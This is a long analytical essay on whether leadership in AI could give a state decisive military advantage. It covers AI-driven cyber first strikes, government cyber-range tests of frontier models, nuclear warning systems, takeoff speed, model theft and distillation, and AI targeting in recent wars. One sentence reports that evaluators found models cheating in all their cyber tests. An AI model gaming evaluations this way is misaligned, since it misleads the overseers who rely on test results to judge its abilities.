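A country that can't destroy its rival's missiles might try to defeat it by attacking its computers. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon was a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to retaliate in kind. The phrase adapts a term from nuclear strategy, where a "splendid first strike" destroys an enemy's entire arsenal at once. The cyber version might cut off electricity, banking and military communications across a country.

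### A chain of five links

An attack on this scale requires a series of steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. The best public evidence on which steps AI can carry out comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models.

| Link | What the attacker must do | Do AISI's simulated attacks test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find flaws | Discover weaknesses in the victim's software | Yes |
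| Gain access | Get into each network, including isolated ones | Partly, since the models began with some access |
| Stay hidden | Avoid discovery until the strike | Hardly, since no security staff were watching |
| Act everywhere at once | Damage many different systems at the same moment | No |
| Prevent a reply in kind | Leave the victim unable to hack back | No |

Human hackers can already stay hidden for years. American agencies reported in 2024 that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. Staying hidden in many networks at once is much harder. An attacker might break into 100 networks and then have to wait six months for the right moment. If each network's defenders have a 1 percent chance per month of noticing, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^600, or about 0.2 percent. One discovery might not ruin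 the plan, but it would lead defenders elsewhere to search their own networks.

AI could help mainly by shortening the wait between breaking in and striking. An attacker that broke into all 100 networks in the two days before the strike would have about a 94 percent chance of going unnoticed, given the same monthly risk of detection. The real figure would probably be lower, because intruders in a hurry are easier to spot.

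Doing lasting damage is also difficult. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but workers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating switches by hand. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces used, but Ukraine kept fighting. An AI might attack far more systems at once, but it would have to prepare separately for each type of equipment and couldn't rehearse on the actual targets.

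The victim could still retaliate after its computers were wrecked, because its hackers need little equipment, can work from another country, and may have planted a way into the attacker's networks years earlier. A "splendid" first cyber strike, one that prevents retaliation, therefore requires the attacker to have excellent cyber defenses.

### What AISI has measured

AISI tests whether AI models can carry out whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

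In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 percent of the time on separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

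A later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The model also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of control equipment that runs industrial plants, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial machinery.

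AISI also tracks progress with shorter tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then finds the length of the longest tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

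These figures show the direction of progress better than its exact speed. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks were too easy to show its limits. AISI also restricted how much text a model could process on each task, which made the models look weaker than they are. But AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to measure.

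### A harder target

AISI spent five months building a tougher range called Zero Energy and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved it.

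GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range, a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

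The test was easier than AISI intended, because a setup error let the models reach internal services from the start, though without passwords. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The simulated network had automated protection but no security team and, unlike most companies' networks, no cloud services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

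Zero Energy is strong evidence that AI can find its way through an unfamiliar network, but it doesn't show what would happen if people were actively defending it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recently had human hackers attack two infrastructure organizations in the same way at the same time. At one, staff took infected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the hackers read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed. The hackers gained control of both networks, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), so even a quick response may not stop attackers from taking over. An AI attacker might react faster than any human team, but the defenders could use AI too.

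The ranges also don't test whether an attacker can reach a network with no internet connection. Stuxnet probably got into its Iranian target on a USB drive. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, 24 percent of respondents from industrial organizations named removable media such as USB drives and engineers' laptops as a way in for attackers, up from 15 percent a year earlier. The share naming suppliers rose from 21 to 30 percent, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Isolation therefore slows attackers and often makes them depend on a person or a delivery, which an AI can't speed up much.

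### What governments are doing with these models

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks, appears to be using Mythos for defense and testing it for attack. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials. In *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a newspaper report that ChinaTechNews republished, unnamed senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder for them to find and fix flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. Current and former officials, also unnamed, said the agency was testing whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks.

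Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays the stronger claim that the NSA was already using the model in offensive operations and had about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working there. An agency might test a tool that turns out not to work, so the officials' account of the tests shows interest in attacking with AI but not success at it.

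The NSA's access also depends on politics. Parts of the agency lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, in June after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A senior official who had recently left government told the newspaper that shutting off Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

Other states are unlikely to refrain from using AI in cyberattacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese government hackers had used autonomous AI tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a defense contractor, and its report urges the United States to build "cyber overmatch", so the company has an interest in making the threat look serious.

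A state can't safely stockpile software flaws for a single large cyberattack, because a flaw becomes useless as soon as the victim fixes it, which may happen by chance in a routine update. Nuclear warheads work for decades, and this is an important difference that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, misses when he compares the capabilities of AI to "digital nuclear weapons". However, AI might give a state the ability to find new flaws quickly, and the state could hold that ability in reserve.

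### Nuclear command and control

A cyberattack on a nuclear-armed state could give the attacker a strategic monopoly only if it also disabled the state's nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors and networks it uses to decide on and order nuclear use. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani listed disabling command and control as one of three ways to defeat retaliation, along with destroying the weapons and intercepting the missiles.

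Governments keep their most sensitive nuclear command networks off the internet, and some of the equipment is so old that few hackers would know how to use it. The US Air Force stored data on eight-inch floppy disks in one nuclear command system until 2019. Commanders can also send orders by cable, satellite, aircraft and low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines, among other routes, and an attacker would have to block all of them at once. In 2010 a hardware fault cut off launch crews in Wyoming from 50 missiles for about 45 minutes, but a command aircraft could still have launched them.

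The networks that control nuclear weapons still have weak points. They rely on warning data from satellites and radars around the world, they use parts and software from outside companies, and technicians connect their own equipment to them to do repairs. In 2008 malicious software from a flash drive spread into classified American military networks, and the Pentagon needed about 14 months to remove it. Winter-Levy suggests that AI might also hack the systems a state uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. The American government seems to take such dangers seriously. According to the report on the NSA, the government told AI companies in August that it would check whether new models could break into the networks that control nuclear weapons.

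A state that hacked its rival's nuclear forces would want to keep the missiles in their silos, since they would probably be aimed at it. Blocking every launch order would be extremely difficult, and Britain's sealed letters and Russia's Perimeter system exist for cases where leaders can't give orders. It might be enough to make the rival's leaders doubt their warning data for ten minutes, about as long as a missile from a nearby submarine needs to reach most silos.

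Some invented numbers show how this could work. Leaders in a crisis think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear attack on any given day. Their sensors detect 99 percent of real attacks and give a serious false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. When an alarm sounds, it is about 91 percent likely to be real. If a hacker makes false alarms ten times as common, the sensors still detect 99 percent of real attacks, but an alarm is only about 50 percent likely to be real, so a sensible leader would hesitate.

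The same trick could instead make leaders more likely to believe an alarm, because if they discover that someone has tampered with their warning system, they may conclude that an attack is coming. If they raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the next alarm is again about 91 percent likely to be real. They might also launch in response to a false alarm that the hacker created. An attacker can't know beforehand how its victim will react, so tampering would be very dangerous, but a state that had already decided to strike might still try it.

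The best protection is to have several kinds of sensors that don't depend on the same computers. In November 1979, someone mistakenly fed a training exercise into the American air defense command's computers, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers recognized the false alarm within minutes by checking directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. A hacker today would have to corrupt the data from both the satellites and the radars so that they matched. None of AISI's ranges comes close to testing this.

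Doubt would matter much less to a state that trusts its submarines, because its leaders could wait until the first warheads exploded and still retaliate.

### Whether attack or defense gains more

Unlike armies, software makers can search their own products for flaws before an enemy sees them, and once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI model can find 90 of them. If the program's maker uses the model first and fixes those 90, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. An attacker with a better model that can find five more has only those five to exploit. In the long run, the attacker's advantage therefore depends on how much better its model is than the defender's.

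But finding a flaw doesn't fix it. If an organization takes 60 days to install a security update, and attackers need 30 days after the update's release to work out how to exploit the flaw, the organization is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 59 days. In this case, faster AI helps the attacker unless the organization also installs updates faster. That is difficult for hospitals and power companies, which can't easily shut down their systems whenever an update arrives. Some old industrial equipment can't be updated at all.

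Fixing flaws quickly can be disruptive. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that a number of recent outages happened because institutions were taking systems offline to fix flaws and upgrade old technology.

AISI found in mid-2026 that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Users can easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. If the gap stays this small, defenders with early access to the leading models have roughly half a year to fix the vulnerabilities those models find before criminals and poorer states can find them too.

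Evidence so far suggests that attackers are gaining in the short run. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though organizations may also have become more alert to AI. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, an attack that month disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, but regular pension and benefit payments continued. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have made the attack possible, but investigators hadn't finished their work. The NCSC also found that attackers were using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, rather than to discover new kinds of attack.

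Easier cyberattacks would harm the many organizations with poor security, but they fall far short of making possible a "splendid" first strike, one that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. They help every attacker, including a victim who wants to strike back. The United States might find this especially troubling because private companies own so much of its infrastructure, and the government can't order them to install updates overnight.

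A decisive advantage is more likely to come from combining attack with defense. A state with the best model could fix its own networks, remove foreign hackers from them, and then attack a rival that had done neither. A responsible government should take the first two steps with such a model, but a worried rival might see them as preparation for the third. The rival could also lose its access to the other country's networks just when it most wanted to keep it.

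## How large a lead would be needed and how long it would last

A country that had secured its own networks and could break into its rival's would lose much of that advantage once the rival had a similar AI model. The value of a lead in AI therefore depends on how long it lasts and on what the leader can do in that time.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

Bostrom's answer depends mainly on the speed of takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, from the online reading group on his book, summarizes the three speeds he distinguishes. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to KatjaGrace, the leading project in some past technology races was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the gap is four months and takeoff lasts a week, the first project will have superintelligence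 for nearly four months before the second begins its takeoff.

Bostrom thinks the leader could also win if the two takeoffs overlapped, because growth that keeps accelerating turns a short delay into a large difference in ability. If a system's ability doubles every month, a project four months behind has one sixteenth of the leader's ability.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that the argument relies on a takeoff of days or even hours, which would leave no time for anyone to interfere. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that a much slower takeoff would be enough. Following a remark by Christiano, he assumed that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years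 earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead would be enough in a world moving 10 times faster, and a lead of about 4 months in one moving 100 times faster.

The historical claim is plausible for single battles but doubtful for conquering the world. The German army of 1939 would have easily defeated any army of 1910, but it would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts that nobody in 1910 could supply. The countries of 1910 also had no nuclear weapons.

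Christiano himself was skeptical that a small group could pull so far ahead, because it would normally do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. In 2014 he estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Budgets are now much larger. Pruet and colleagues note that the largest American cloud companies spent several hundred billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025. A company with $100 billion a year would need to become only 100 times more productive to match the output of Christiano's team after its 10,000-fold gain.

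Kokotajlo replied that the leader doesn't have to outpace everyone else combined, because it can use all the research others publish and keep its own discoveries secret, so it always knows more than any competitor.

Kokotajlo later acknowledged a flaw in this reply. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and everyone else together finds 10 new ones a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If AI speeds the others up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 secrets give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300 secrets, which it could find only by doing a large share of the world's research itself. A slow takeoff can still produce a decisive strategic advantage, but a lead measured in months tends to shrink as the whole field speeds up, unless most of the leader's progress comes from its own AI.

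### What four months are worth

If one country is four months ahead of another and AI makes research ten times faster in both, its lead is worth 40 months of progress at the old pace. For a four-month lead to be worth the 30 years in Kokotajlo's argument, research would have to run 90 times faster.

But weapons also take time to build. If a new weapon takes 36 months to build and the rival is four months behind, the rival will have the design when the leader still has 32 months of building left. If the rival builds equally fast, it will have the weapon in month 40. The leader would then be the only one with the weapon for four months, and the rival would have had almost three years to prepare. If research moves at ten times its old pace, those 32 months would also produce what used to take nearly 27 years, and some of that research could go into a countermeasure.

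| Lead | Speed of research | Worth of the lead at the old pace | Time to build the weapon | When the rival has the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 times | 40 months | 36 months | 32 months before the weapon is ready |
| 4 months | 90 times | 30 years | 36 months | 32 months before the weapon is ready |
| 4 months | 10 times | 40 months | 3 months | 1 month after the weapon is ready |
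| 36 months | 10 times | 30 years | 36 months | Just as the weapon is ready |

A leader that wants a weapon before its rival knows how to build it must either build faster or start further ahead. A short lead is worth much more in hacking than in missiles or ships, because cyberweapons take almost no time to build.

An undersea-sensing example from Pruet and colleagues shows how strange a tenfold speedup from 2030 would be for military planners. By 2040, the field would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one began its first patrol, submarine detection would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

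If two countries followed this path one year apart, the leader would be ahead in undersea sensing by what would have taken ten years at the old pace. But Pimpale allows two to four years for building the surveillance system, so the rival would learn how to build the same sensors, and perhaps how to avoid them, while the leader was still installing its own.

### How much AI speeds up research

The tenfold figure is an assumption, though some people in the industry hope for something similar. Microsoft's chief executive has said he wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI might slow some sciences by helping researchers make good predictions with a wrong theory, which they could then keep for longer. Pruet and colleagues, who quote both views, found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to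 project it.

There is better data on AI research itself, although most of it comes from the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models perform, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of the work at level 4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

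Anthropic produced these figures itself from internal records, including Slack messages. It acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much of the work AI does, and the effect on speed could be much smaller. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the total time and now took none, and nothing else changed, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with most of the remaining work, so the speedup could be higher. A tenfold speedup would require AI to cut the total time by 90 percent.

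Other figures from inside Anthropic show why a large increase in output may bring a smaller increase in speed. Engineers submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, but the researchers behind the figure admit in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* that more code isn't necessarily better code. Human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

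Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents working with Anthropic's employees spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If people replied no faster, even an infinitely fast model would shorten a session by only about 20 percent. The company still gets more done because employees can run many sessions at once, but each person can supervise only a limited number.

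Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that AI is speeding up the company's work, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If the pace has less than doubled, a four-month lead equals less than eight months of progress at the old pace.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its model, but METR criticized the survey's small sample and framing, and noted that people have difficulty judging such things accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it completely. Anthropic's index, published after this review, does cover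 partial automation.

### Whether the speedup would feed itself

A modest speedup could become a large one if better AI kept making AI research faster. Bostrom expresses the question as a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. The effort doesn't depend on the system's capability when people do all the research, but it grows as the system improves once the system does most of the research itself.

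Suppose an AI system does all the work of improving itself, and its effort is proportional to its ability. If improvement gets no harder, ability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If difficulty rises in proportion to ability, it cancels out the added effort, and ability grows by the same amount each year. If difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows down. Each doubling takes less time than the last only if improvement gets easier as the system gets better.

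Nobody knows which case applies to AI. *Against racing to AGI* cites evidence of diminishing returns from adding computing power and data. Better algorithms might make up for this if AI can keep finding them, but they could also get harder to find. Chips and energy could run short as well. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall for such reasons because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is some evidence that improvement hasn't become much harder yet, but companies have also been spending far more every year, which could hide growing difficulty.

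A self-sustaining speedup would help the leader most if its rival had not yet reached the point where the speedup starts. A rival only four months behind would probably start its own before the leader could build many weapons.

### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download the weights of open models, so their lag behind closed models shows how soon other countries can have something close to the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. For hacking, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months. Many of the strongest open models come from China, so these are also rough estimates of how far China is behind the United States.

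Stanford University's AI Index tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. The gap fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition, according to Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*. But people's preferences between chatbots' answers are weak evidence of a model's ability to design a weapon, and a percentage can't easily be converted into months of lead.

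All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If a company kept its best model to itself for six months, the real gap could be much larger than the public one. Kokotajlo predicted that the leading companies would "go quiet" in this way early in the transition. But a gap between countries overstates the leading company's margin over its nearest competitor, because the United States has several companies close to the frontier.

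*Against racing to AGI* adds that dominance may require a large gap. On an imaginary scale, a system at level 30 might easily defeat an opponent whose AI was at level 15, but not one at level 29. If so, the number of levels between the two would matter much more than who reached any particular level first.

### Copying, stealing and changing jobs

Followers rarely have to repeat everything the leader did. One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This requires only the teacher's outputs, so it works even if the teacher's owner never releases the weights. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed.

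His example is a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a capable student model for $600, compared with the $82,000 he gives as the cost of training Meta's Llama. But the researchers started from the already trained Llama and used an OpenAI model as the teacher, so the $600 paid only for improving an existing model's behavior. Distillation can save a follower a great deal of work, but the follower still needs a strong starting model and enough chips to train it.

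A company can prevent distillation by keeping a model secret, but then it can't sell access to it. Kokotajlo thought investors or a government could fund a leading project for about five years. That was more plausible in 2019, when DeepMind was losing about $1 billion a year, than it is now that frontier development requires hundreds of billions of dollars. A government might pay for a secret model to gain military superiority, but it would have to replace the revenue from customers as well as the money from investors.

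Elbaum proposes a middle course in which the Pentagon would station liaison officers inside AI companies. When the officers saw a breakthrough coming, the armed forces would get the model before the public did and could adapt it with fresh battlefield data. This would give the Pentagon a head start of perhaps weeks or months, which could be useful for software but not for anything that takes years to build.

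A rival could also steal the model. *Against racing to AGI* refers to a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can keep out the best-funded attacks by states. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. A successful theft would immediately close the gap between the two countries' best models. But the thief would fall behind again and have to repeat the theft unless it had the people and computers to improve the model as fast as its owner did. After four months of research at ten times the old pace, the stolen model would be as outdated as a model more than three years old is today.

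Ideas also spread when skilled people leave. In the 18th century, Britain tried to protect its technology by banning the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled textile workers. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and built similar machinery there from memory. Today, California does not enforce most agreements that would stop an AI researcher from joining a competitor. Kokotajlo argues that a single AI project should leak less than an entire economy, which is reasonable, but many researchers would have to keep the project's secrets and remain in their jobs.

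Even perfect secrecy doesn't prevent others from having the same idea. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, secretly invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. One of its mathematicians worked out a practical method in 1973, and three academics in the United States independently found essentially the same one in 1977. Pruet and colleagues note that AI could make such secrets easier to keep or easier for a rival to work out, but nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

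### Computing power and export controls

Chips are much harder to copy than ideas. The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and members of Congress have since pushed for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. If computing power determines how fast a country can do AI research, these controls could keep China from catching up even if it had the same model.

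Suppose two countries have identical models, but one has ten times as many chips and can therefore run ten times as many AI researchers. Its research would be less than ten times faster, because some of the researchers would duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiment. If each doubling of their number makes research 50 percent faster, ten times as many would make it about 3.8 times faster. The country with fewer chips would then need a year to make the progress the other made in just over three months. Unless it could copy the results, it would fall almost nine months further behind every year. An advantage in computing power can therefore widen a country's lead in AI over time, which a head start alone usually can't do.

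Pruet and colleagues also warn that a country could invest too heavily in computing power and lose ground to rivals that spent their money better. If the important thresholds need far more computing power than anyone has used so far, perhaps only the United States and China could reach them, and other countries might become militarily irrelevant. If they need little computing power, small groups could reach them too.

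Elbaum argues that distillation makes traditional export controls insufficient, since a student model needs far less data and computing power than its teacher. He is right that the controls haven't stopped Chinese models from improving, but this doesn't show that they have failed, because the gap might have closed sooner without them. The controls may also matter more in the future, because a follower can train one good chatbot with a limited supply of chips but would need an enormous supply to run millions of AI systems doing research.

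The controls could also weaken for political reasons. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, then one of its most powerful, to approved customers in China. Nearly a year later, his treasury secretary promised that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips. A lead that depends on export controls can last only as long as the policy does, and China is meanwhile trying to make chips good enough that it no longer needs American ones.

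### From a design to a weapon

The original Manhattan Project took about three years, from the summer of 1942 to the first test in July 1945. More than 90 percent of the money went into building plants and producing uranium and plutonium. A perfect design for the bomb in 1942 would have saved the scientists at Los Alamos much work, but the United States would still have had to build those plants.

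Weapons that need no new science can also take years to produce in quantity. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 standard 155-millimeter artillery shells a month. Three years later it was making roughly 40,000 a month, far short of its goal of 100,000, because it lacked machine tools, explosives and factory space.

Tests cause further delays. The US Army planned to field its first hypersonic missiles in 2023, but after several failed or abandoned tests, the missile didn't make a successful full flight until 2024. AI could make such failures less common by finding design mistakes before anyone builds the missile, but it would still need flight tests.

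Aschenbrenner's robot factories could make all of this much faster, but *Against racing to AGI* cites slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that an AI lead will soon produce enough weapons for dominance. The United States is also weak in robotics. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world's total, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If China received an American weapon design four months late but could build the weapon in 12 months while the United States took 18, China would have it two months earlier.

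## Whether armed forces can turn better AI into victory

A country that gets a new weapon first may not win with it. The best recent evidence about AI in combat comes from the war in Iran, where the United States used AI to select targets, and the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides have put AI on drones.

### From sensor data to a strike

In an AI targeting system, a model searches data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted messages for patterns it learned from earlier examples, such as the outline of a missile launcher. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, explain that such models usually produce a score, and that the system acts when the score crosses a threshold. It might add an object to a list of possible targets. People then check the object, decide whether they may lawfully attack it, choose a weapon and ask a commander for approval. Pentagon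 strategy documents leave these decisions to military leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

Most of the time that AI saves in targeting, and most of the errors it causes, come from its list of suspected targets. Suppose satellites photograph 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. A model finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, so 99 of the 189 entries on its list are mistakes. At a minute per vehicle, one analyst could check the list in about three hours, whereas checking all 10,000 vehicles would take about a week of nonstop work. But if a commander skipped the check to save time, more than half the strikes would hit vehicles that aren't launchers. Raising the model's threshold for flagging a vehicle would remove some of the mistakes, but the model would also miss more launchers.

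Checking the picture carefully can't correct every error. For example, a model may correctly recognize a building that an old military database still lists as an army site because nobody recorded that the army moved out years ago.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Pentagon's best-known targeting system, Maven, dates from 2017. It detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to anything unusual almost immediately, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work comparable to that done by more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

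Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose rate fell below 30 percent in snow. Maven has changed a great deal since then, so these figures are weak evidence of its accuracy today.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools. He said the tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, but that people always made the final decision to fire.

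We can't tell from these statements how many of the 1,000 targets the United States would have missed without AI. American intelligence agencies had studied Iran for decades and surely had long target lists before the war. Militaries also launched large opening attacks before Maven. In 1991, the coalition against Iraq flew more than 2,000 sorties (individual aircraft missions) on the first day.

Maven's speed also depends on having enough computers. It handles secret data, so it can run only on machines approved for that data, and the Pentagon can't add capacity by renting space in an ordinary commercial data center when a war begins. A shortage of approved machines would slow Maven during a war, when commanders need it most.

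The worst known error happened on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had relied on outdated intelligence about the building, which had once been part of a neighboring naval base.

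The reported findings established only that the intelligence was out of date, not that AI had picked the school, as many people suspected. Similar mistakes happened long before AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had misidentified the building. But a faster process could make such mistakes more likely by giving officers less time to notice that a target's details are old.

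AI probably made the campaign faster, but there is little sign that it changed the result. The United States had far stronger air forces than Iran and, without Maven, would very probably have destroyed many of the same targets, but more slowly. Despite the fast start, Iran kept firing missiles and drones for weeks and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

Faster targeting also uses up weapons faster, and finding more targets is of little use to an army that has run out of missiles. A separate GAO report found that American stocks of Tomahawk cruise missiles and Patriot interceptors were running low, partly because of the war with Iran, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Amerykański arsenał na wyczerpaniu. Raport ujawnia poważne braki w zapasach amunicji*. The Navy has begun returning retired Tomahawks to service after inspecting them. The White House says stocks are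 sufficient for the president's goals.

### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI has sometimes determined whether an attack works. Both sides use huge numbers of drones. But in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 talk he gave after visiting Ukraine, Scharre noted that people still piloted most of them remotely. These drones depend on a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

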